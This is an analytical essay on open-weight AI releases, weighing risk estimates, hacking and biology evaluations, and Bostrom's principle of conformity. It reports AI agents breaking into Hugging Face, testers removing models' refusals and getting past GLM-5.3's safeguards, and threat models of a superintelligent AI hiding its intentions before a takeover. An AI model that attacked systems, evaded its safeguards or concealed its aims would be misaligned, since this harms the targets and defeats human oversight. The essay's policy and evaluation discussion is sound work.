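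Either the risk or the lost sales alone would be enough for OpenAI to withhold its flagship. The model's score would rise only to zero if it were perfectly safe, and would be −1 if OpenAI had no sales to lose. A model that trails the frontier is safer to publish, and giving it away loses less revenue, so a company concerned about risk would have released the same model as one concerned about revenue.

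gpt-oss shows that a company can expect AI to be extremely dangerous and still release weights. Google is a similar case, since Hassabis signed the extinction statement and the company publishes its Gemma models. Such a company considers the risk of the particular model, including how much risk it adds to what others have already published.

### How closely optimism and openness go together

Heads of AI companies who dismiss the risk of catastrophe tend to defend open weights, and Amodei, who fears catastrophe, is the most sceptical of open weights. Musk is the clearest exception. 机构调研记 reports that he fully supported the July letter, and carries the headline of an interview published the same day in which he said that AI might wipe out humanity. He compared AI to a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding, and said he would still get on board and enjoy the ride. Low estimates of risk don't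 explain his support for open weights, unless he thinks that published models add little to the danger.

The connection between leaders' fears and openness is weaker for what companies publish. Altman and Hassabis fear catastrophe and withhold the weights of their flagship models, but Alibaba and Meta also withhold theirs, as Mistral did in 2024. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models, but may lose little revenue by doing so. Whether a company has a leading model it can sell is a better predictor of whether it will release that model's weights than its leaders' fears are.

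Differences in risk could still explain part of that pattern. The developer with the strongest model is usually the first to see what such a model can do, and also has the most to lose by giving it away. Altman's own company's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which he called the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, according to Huxiu. If Mistral's models had done the same, Mensch might have become more cautious too.

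Anthropic fits the low-risk explanation well, because it rates the risk of open weights higher than the releasers do and has not released the weights of any Claude model. OpenAI and Google fit it only in part. Their leaders worry more than Zuckerberg or Mensch do about where AI is heading, but when they took a public position on open weights, they endorsed the releasers' view of the risk.

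## Were the releasers' risk estimates too low?

The unilateralist's curse does harm only if the releases it leads to are bad on balance. A developer can be more optimistic than all its rivals and still be right. To judge whether the releasers were right, we need to know what people have done with their models and what those people could have done without them.

### The baseline matters

The marginal risk of a release depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 3% with the best open model already available and 3.5% with a new one. The new model adds 1.5 percentage points over the search engine, but only 0.5 over the existing open model. Zuckerberg used search engines as the baseline in 2024, while OpenAI gave more weight to the comparison with existing open models when it published gpt-oss in 2025.

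The second baseline measures what a developer's own decision changes, but it rises with every release. If ten companies in turn publish models that are each 5% more useful to attackers than the last, the tenth is 63% more useful than the original baseline, even though each company can truthfully say that it added little. The same logic applies to benefits, since the tenth good open model helps people less than the first did.

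In 2024, NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk and concluded that the US government should monitor them rather than restrict them. It thought existing evidence was a poor guide to what future models could do, and that the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to quantify even with a perfect forecast of those models' abilities. NTIA suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, because open models would probably show similar abilities within months or years.

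CAISI and AISI now do much of the monitoring that NTIA had in mind. Political pressure has also grown. In July 2026, Lawfare repeated a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban. American companies were still publishing weights in December.

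### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most developers of open models used to measure safety by how often a model refused harmful requests, though anyone can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to release it.

The team imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They played that attacker by producing a version that almost never refused, then used OpenAI's best methods to train it further in biology and hacking.

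The modified model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was also worse than o3 at hacking, and OpenAI thought even the best models of the time were far less skilled than expert human attackers.

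Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that a version of gpt-oss given extra training did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival models extra training, so their comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

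OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss is the most careful that any major developer has made public for a release, but it has limits. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. The margin of safety was also thin, because when gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology.

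### How quickly open models learned to hack

A year later, open models were much better at hacking. In November 2025, CAISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. The next summer's models made larger gains on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards taking control of software when given a known flaw. The test uses 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser.

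The scores below come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The testers used different set-ups, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | Weights | Announced in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
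|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 57% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 54% | eWeek |

Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. But it completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

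Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

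Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. The newest closed models were still ahead. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247.

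### What happened after GLM-5.3

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the consequences could be severe once abilities like the model's spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model. GLM-5.3 was a partial test of that prediction.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, reviews the results so far. In early October he had written that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little sign that much had changed. He had concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Later that month there was a rush of critical security flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October". At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his view, but was nervous about it and no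 longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

The number of newly disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence, because it rises when either defenders or attackers look harder. Z.ai alone has listed 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a weakness in Firefox that could let a malicious website take files from a visitor's computer, but a criminal would still need to set up such a site and attract victims to it.

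The most alarming predictions about open-weight hacking look exaggerated so far, but Lambert's claim about April is harder to accept. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had months to repair that software before criminals began attacking it with GLM-5.3 in the autumn. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the defenders. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos closed may therefore explain some of the calm after GLM-5.3.

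### Misuse on record

The best-documented harm from open weights is the use of image generators to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Anyone who released such a generator expecting negligible misuse was wrong, even if millions of people also used it to make harmless pictures.

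There is less evidence of harm from language models. Casper and colleagues cite variants trained specifically for malicious tasks, and thousands of others with their safeguards disabled. These variants show that the tools are available, but they don't show how much damage the tools have done. Many people who want a model without refusals have lawful uses for it.

Nobody can monitor private copies of an open model, so its misuse is less likely to be discovered than misuse of a closed service. A short list of known crimes is therefore weaker evidence of safety for DeepSeek than it would be for OpenAI.

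### The Hugging Face incident

The most striking attack of 2026 came from a closed developer's models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its AI system. SC Media reports that Hugging Face's staff then analysed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions to work out what they had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says commercial services blocked this work because it involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff therefore ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The company says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, partly so that stolen passwords and other evidence never leave their systems.

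EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says that the security team had already contained the intrusion when it began using GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, in the forensic review. The model made the investigation faster, which is a real benefit. Fortune (2026), however, reported that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack as well as to understand its scope, and the incident is often described as an open model fighting off a closed one.

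Defenders could also get this help without public weights. A closed developer could approve security teams in advance and relax its filters for them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company under attack may not have been approved yet, and it cannot wait days. Open weights are more dependable for small organisations that no developer has vetted.

Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders can use it. A software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines within days, so defenders have an advantage in cybersecurity if they find the flaw first. But hospitals, local governments and small businesses often install fixes late, and an attacker needs only one target that hasn't installed the fix. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand seems to regard the spread of these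 abilities as a settled fact. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the alliance's joint warning of June 2026 as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

### Why biology may be different

Supporters of open weights often extend the argument about cybersecurity to AI in general, as Zuckerberg does in his balance-of-power argument. In its reply to the July letter, Anthropic objects that biology may not work this way. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defenders would then have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which takes years even when it goes well, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

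Defenders can also prepare for biological attacks, by screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. But these measures depend on laboratories, factories and laws, so defenders can't put them in place just by having the same AI model as the attacker. The argument that good people with AI will stop bad people with AI is therefore much weaker in biology than in cybersecurity.

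The evidence on what open models can do in biology is less direct. AISI's trends report says that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and cyber tasks, and refused none of the sensitive ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

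By mid-2026, then, open models had probably reached the level at which OpenAI and Anthropic had begun adding special biological safeguards to their own products a year earlier. The two companies added them because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice, though they had not seen this happen. Even when a test shows that a model knows more than a virologist, a novice with the model's advice might still fail in the laboratory.

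### Safeguards that might survive release

A developer could publish weights with less risk if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Removing such material from the training data has worked in some experiments and failed in others. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. In one of them, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

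OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training. The finished model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that step. The research suggests that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of knowledge and works poorly on narrow topics or general attitudes, such as willingness to refuse. It may not work at all for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

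According to Casper and colleagues, someone with enough data and further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that difficult. This could still help in biology, because a lone amateur who has to collect specialist data and retrain a large model may give up, though a government would not.

### 100,000 expected deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He estimates that publishing the weights of AI models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation if the models could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons.

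Most of this comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed roughly 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks the models would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19.

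The estimate compares a world with such open models to one where only closed models have these abilities and strong safeguards prevent misuse. It also depends on how many people with at least slight competence would attempt an attack, which nobody knows. Greenblatt thinks a few well-publicised cases could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. A commenter replied that terrorists could already do far more damage than they do by simple means, so few seem to be trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agrees that such people are rare, but thinks a few barely competent attempts would be enough to account for probabilities this low.

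If each death counts as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, releasing the weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to economic output compared with offering the same models as a service, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

Even so, he thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and modify capable models, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both might lower the chance of a takeover.

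This argument for open models depends heavily on how many people someone expects AI to kill. Greenblatt expects it to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If open models caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, 500,000 people would die, so releasing the models would be worth it if that reduced the larger danger by just 0.03%. Someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, about eight million people, would need a reduction of about 6%. Mensch considers human extinction by AI fanciful, so he could not use this argument. If he accepted Greenblatt's biological estimate, he would have a stronger reason than Greenblatt to withhold models.

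The assumed benefit to safety research is also debatable. Another commenter found that researchers had hardly used the full-sized DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could publish small models and keep the large ones closed without hindering research much. Greenblatt expected researchers to move to larger models but accepted that the effect was uncertain. Greenblatt also wrote that better access to closed models would make open ones much less valuable.

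He does not campaign for these releases, and he calls publishing such a model "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial body makes the decision. He would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research by about half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or significantly speed up research into new biological weapons.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

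The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar position for political reasons. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that open weights won't be sustainable in the long run, but he would rather wait for this to become obvious than fight for a ban. He thinks the public resists precautions before a disaster and demands them afterwards, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers that would arrive without warning.

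A takeover by a superintelligent AI would come without warning, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Alexander thinks open weights add little to this danger, since closed models will reach that level about six months earlier and nobody knows how to make them safe either. Hacking does give warning, because criminals will cause billions of dollars in damage and governments will act long before the internet collapses.

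Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but applies the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one. Alexander argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one will be enough to cause a ban.

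Alexander acknowledges that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes before a large one. If people attempt an AI-assisted attack once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance of no attempt during a year in which models go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. With four attempts a year, the chance would be about 2%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks damage from hacking would alert governments in any case.

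A ban would also leave published models in circulation, and people could keep improving them. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the last model published before the ban is far below the dangerous level. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after its predecessor, and the new model more than doubled the old one's ExploitBench score. A similar jump in biology could use up the warning period in a single release.

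### What the public got in return

The benefits of open weights are easier to identify than to measure. Casper and colleagues say DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and AISI uses open weights for some of its work. AI Frontiers counted more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models by August 2025, along with 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face users were downloading gpt-oss-120b over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Many of those versions and downloads may have served no purpose, but the totals suggest that developers do a lot with open weights that they could not do with a closed service.

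Price is the best-measured benefit. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro $0.28. The comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, so it partly reflects Chinese companies' low pricing, which they could offer on closed models too. The tasks involved hacking, so criminals would get the same lower prices as security teams.

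Open models can also push closed developers to lower their prices. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled the agentic abilities of leading American models at about half the running cost. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the fall in AI prices is due to open weights and how much to cheaper computing and ordinary competition.

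### Which releases look justified so far

The evidence supports the low risk estimates for most language models that companies released up to 2025, including Llama, Mistral's early models, DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss. These models were useful to many people and gave attackers little that other tools did not. The evidence is strongest for gpt-oss, because OpenAI tried to find the worst harm that others could do with it. DeepSeek seems to have been right about R1 too, but it published much less evidence that it had studied the gravest dangers. The record is worse for the image generators that people have used to make child abuse material.

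No catastrophe is known to have resulted from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and GLM-5.2 demonstrably helped at Hugging Face. The biological risk from both models is unresolved. It is too early to judge the release of GLM-5.3, which spread the ability to build complete attacks on software well before most organisations had prepared. Companies that later released models with weaker hacking skills, as Mistral did in October, probably added little to that danger.

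The absence of disasters is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. In August 2025 AI Frontiers argued that restrictions need confident evidence of harm, and that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The second claim was reasonable then, but it was out of date for hacking within a year. A year without a disaster also wouldn't count for much against Greenblatt's estimate. If open models raise the chance of a pandemic by 0.33 percentage points a year, they will cause no pandemic in 99.67% of years, which is almost what someone who thinks the added risk is zero would predict. Even if each of ten releases had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 74% chance that none of them did.

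## Would the principle of conformity have required them to hold back?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how the release will turn out. Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule for that decision, the principle of conformity. It applies to people "acting out of concern for the common good" when each can take or block a step regardless of what the others think. Each should reduce their likelihood of "unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" enough that, if everyone did the same, the group could expect to take neither too many such steps nor too few.

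The principle of conformity doesn't forbid anyone to act alone. A group that followed it would still publish most of the models worth publishing. The principle also limits people who want to stop others from acting, so a developer that could veto everyone else's releases should hesitate to do so on its own judgement.

### Whom the rule addresses

The principle applies only to those acting out of concern for the common good, so it doesn't cover a company that publishes weights purely for profit. Such a company still faces the more ordinary objection to endangering other people for money. But companies that release weights seldom describe profit as their only motive. Zuckerberg, Mensch and Liang have all defended open models as good for people outside their companies. Anyone who defends a release in those terms has accepted that condition, whatever their private motives are.

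The principle is also meant for cases where others could have taken the same step and have not. Mistral's Large 4 hardly fits, because stronger open models were already available. A better example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that could build complete attacks on software by itself. When Z.ai announced it in August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already had closed models with strong hacking skills, and neither had published the weights. This makes GLM-5.3 a good case for working out what the principle would have required. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply.

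### Sharing the evidence first

The simplest option was for Z.ai to show its test results to the other developers with comparable models and ask for theirs. Anthropic had spent months watching selected defenders use Mythos Preview, so it had some idea of how many flaws such a model could find and how quickly software companies repaired them. If outsiders had tested Z.ai's safeguards during its two-week delay, the company would have learned that the safeguards were still weak in time to extend the delay.

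Bostrom and colleagues expect this approach to fail in many cases. Talking takes time, and developers may not know who else has a comparable model. The evidence can also be dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a browser would help anyone trying to do the same. Commercial rivals have further reasons for secrecy, particularly if one is American and the other Chinese. A government institute such as AISI could help by collecting each developer's results and passing on only the conclusions.

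In the earlier example, pooling risk estimates stopped only the developer that had estimated the risk as low, not those motivated by their values or by profit. Shared evidence should therefore be most useful with someone like Mensch, but he distrusts his rivals' warnings, so the evidence would have to come from someone who doesn't compete with him.

### Allowing for being the most hopeful

Like careful bidders at auctions, developers can correct for the curse without talking to each other by setting a higher threshold for release. Under the thresholds worked out earlier, a developer that valued a release at 0.8 would publish it in a group of two, where the threshold is 0.54, but withhold it in a group of four, where the threshold is 1.

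The size of the correction depends on how many rivals might really publish. With five developers, the threshold is about 1.13. If three of them would never publish a flagship model, however safe, because they would lose too many sales, their restraint is no evidence about the release. The remaining two should then act as if they were the whole group, with a threshold of 0.54. DeepSeek could reasonably discount OpenAI's and Google's decisions to keep their flagship models closed for this reason. It would have less reason to discount the view of Anthropic, which has explained why it thinks open weights may carry a higher risk, although Anthropic also has sales to protect.

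Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation, because they reason less well than the agents in the model and can rarely put a single number on the value of an action. A developer can still do a rough version. If none of its peers are willing to publish, it should want the benefits of release to clearly outweigh the harms.

It is harder to say whether the correction applies to values. That depends on whether a developer can be wrong about how much dispersed power matters. If it can, the developer that cares most about dispersed power has probably overrated it, and should allow for that as it would for a low estimate of risk. Otherwise, having unusual values is no sign of error. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* takes roughly the second view, and concludes that the curse no longer follows when people have fundamentally different values. A developer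 motivated by profit could also correct its estimate of the public benefit perfectly and still release the model.

### Deferring in action

Under Bostrom and colleagues' remaining approach, a developer keeps its own opinion but doesn't act on it unilaterally. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". The group needs some way to decide, and almost any procedure that takes the decision away from its most optimistic member would help. Even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, though Bostrom and colleagues don't expect any group to adopt that rule.

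Scientists have done better, through agreements that did not begin as laws. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for the research. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse.

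Using the same assumptions as before, these are the chances that five developers would publish a bad release and a good one.

| How the group decides | Publishes a release worth −1 | Publishes a release worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts on its own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One developer, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each publishes only if its estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
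| All five vote, and the majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five pool their evidence and act on the average | 1% | 99% |

A vote does almost as well as pooling the evidence, and it requires the developers to agree only on the procedure. It could therefore stop a releaser whose values differ from everyone else's. Company C in the earlier example, which published because it wanted power dispersed, could have lost a vote and abided by the result. Bostrom and colleagues think that people with different moral theories could accept such a rule. Someone who believes that morality consists of the rules with the best consequences might count deference among those rules, while others might treat it as a guideline that helps them do what they already have reason to do.

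Voting is less effective against self-interest. If the hope of profit raised every developer's estimate by 0.5, the chance that a majority would favor the release worth −1 would rise from 3% to 17%. If the fear of lost sales lowered every estimate by the same amount, the group would have a 17% chance of rejecting a release worth +1.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers who can't hold a vote should each imagine one and publish only if they expect a majority in favour. This does little to restrain a developer that knows nothing about the others. Its own opinion is its only evidence of theirs, so if it likes the release, it will expect them to like it too. By 2026 developers knew much more about each other, from published policies, public letters and years of releases. Z.ai could have guessed that Anthropic would vote against publishing GLM-5.3, at least until outsiders had tested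 it.

### Who gets a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues mostly imagine a vote among those able to take the step, partly because that group is easy to identify, but they leave open whether it should be larger or smaller. For GLM-5.3, the choice of group might have determined whether the principle required holding back. The verdicts below are guesses based on what each group did or said in 2026.

| Who votes | Likely verdict on GLM-5.3 | What might distort it |
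|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Against | Free models reduce their sales |
| All developers able to release a strong model | In favour | Many want to publish models of their own |
| Governments | Unclear | National advantage |
| Everyone affected | Against, at least until tested | Few know what the model can do |

The first two groups differ partly because of timing. When a capability is new, only the frontier developers have it, and most of them sell closed models. Some months later, companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta, which publish many of their models, have it too. A developer that expected to lose a vote in August could wait until the voters included these companies. The wait would also give defenders time to repair their software.

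Earlier decisions can also skew a vote among those able to publish. Suppose ten companies could have built a model with strong hacking skills, but four thought it too dangerous and stopped. Of the six that went ahead, four want to publish, so they win the vote four to two. If the companies that stopped could also vote, the proposal to publish would fail six to four.

Some developers might vote without accepting the result. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, five nations can cool the earth's climate, and one wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. Counting its vote seems unfair to the others, who give up some of their freedom to decide. Liang's promise never to go closed puts DeepSeek in a similar position. Excluding DeepSeek would be fairer to the rest, but the agreement would then not cover the company most committed to publishing its models.

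Governments represent far more people than companies do, but they too have rivalries. Fortune (2026) describes Washington debating limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, while Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of global cooperation" and urged countries to oppose the overuse of national security as a justification. The United States might vote against a model, and China for it, because it was Chinese. The result would also depend on how votes were counted. One ballot per country might favour release, because most countries have no frontier developer and would like a strong model that no foreign supplier could switch off.

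Bostrom and colleagues see a moral case for counting the views of everyone affected. If two of the three agents able to act are in favour, but millions of others would bear the consequences and almost all of them object, it seems wrong to count only the three. Nobody has polled the world on open weights, but the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that in September 2023, 47% of American voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. The institute campaigns for caution, and it simplified the question because most people would not have known what weights were.

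More recent polls are about oversight in general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Most (86%) also wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The survey did not mention open weights or define the switch, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Voters who understood this might well object to publishing a frontier model's weights, though perhaps not those of a model behind the frontier.

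Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports similar views from a July poll of 1,690 adults. Of these, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% thought the federal government should be able to block a risky one. Only 9% thought rules drafted by industry were designed mainly to protect the public, so a vote among developers would probably not satisfy the respondents. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and people in poorer countries may value free models more.

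Ordinary voters also know little about any particular model. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues point out that outsiders can't judge whether scientists should publish a dangerous secret unless someone tells them the secret. They suggest that the scientists imagine how the outsiders would vote if they knew it. This problem is smaller for an AI model, because before anyone publishes the weights, outsiders can try the model as a service and independent testers can examine the weights. A panel of citizens could hear the testers' evidence without learning how to carry out an attack.

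### Why the July letter was not a vote

The closest thing to a vote in 2026 was the industry letter supporting open weights, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft. A developer could fairly conclude from it that most large American AI companies did not consider open release wrong in itself.

But the signatories opposed a prohibition and "premature restrictions", which doesn't amount to approving every release. Someone can oppose a ban on publishing research about viruses and still want one particular paper kept private. OpenAI and Google signed while withholding their own flagship models. The early signatories could not have been endorsing GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had not announced it yet.

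The letter's signatories were also an odd mix. Uber, Spotify and DoorDash signed as companies that use AI, though none of them develops frontier models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign. A company that disagreed could only decline to sign, which looks the same as not having been asked. The employees' statement on pacing AI research, which had 1,324 signatures by Willison's count, came out four days after the letter and gives quite a different impression of what the industry wanted.

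### When national laws differ

A developer could argue that it has already deferred to others by obeying the law, but that may not be enough when a release has effects across borders. Bostrom and colleagues recommend following existing laws and customs only where the curse would disappear if everyone followed them. They warn that when an action has effects across borders, deferring to national law recreates the problem among nations, because each nation judges the action for itself and the one with the most favourable opinion is the most likely to allow it.

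This warning applies closely to open weights, because a model published legally in one country soon reaches the others. If five governments assessed a release whose true value was −1, with the same errors as the five developers, the chance that at least one would permit it is again 58%. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 have a similar weakness, because each company sets its own thresholds and the most optimistic company can set the loosest ones.

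The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how little one government can do alone. The Next Web calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic could not enforce a rule based on users' nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried the government. The Next Web concludes that such restrictions take a capability away only from people who follow the rules.

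Publishing GLM-5.3 may have been legal in China, but legality alone would not satisfy the principle. An agreement between the main AI powers would come closer to satisfying it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, thinks limited cooperation with China on preventing biological attacks may be possible, because China would suffer from them too. Such an agreement could leave most releases unrestricted by covering only models that crossed a specified threshold.

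### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle looks doubtful when tested against history. Mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of their contemporaries and powerful institutions. In the 2013 paper's example, if Galileo had followed the principle, he might have concluded that he should stop promoting the idea that the earth goes round the sun.

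David Hornbein gives this admission much more weight in *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* (2020). His examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. He argues that society already discourages such people by punishing dissenters, denying them money and promotion, and appealing to their loyalty. Most new ideas are also hard to carry out, and a general rule in favour of conformity would add one more obstacle. Hornbein would rather have opponents of an action explain the specific harm it would do.

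Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case for the principle because he faced almost exactly the situation it describes. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had clearance to read them, and presumably most thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

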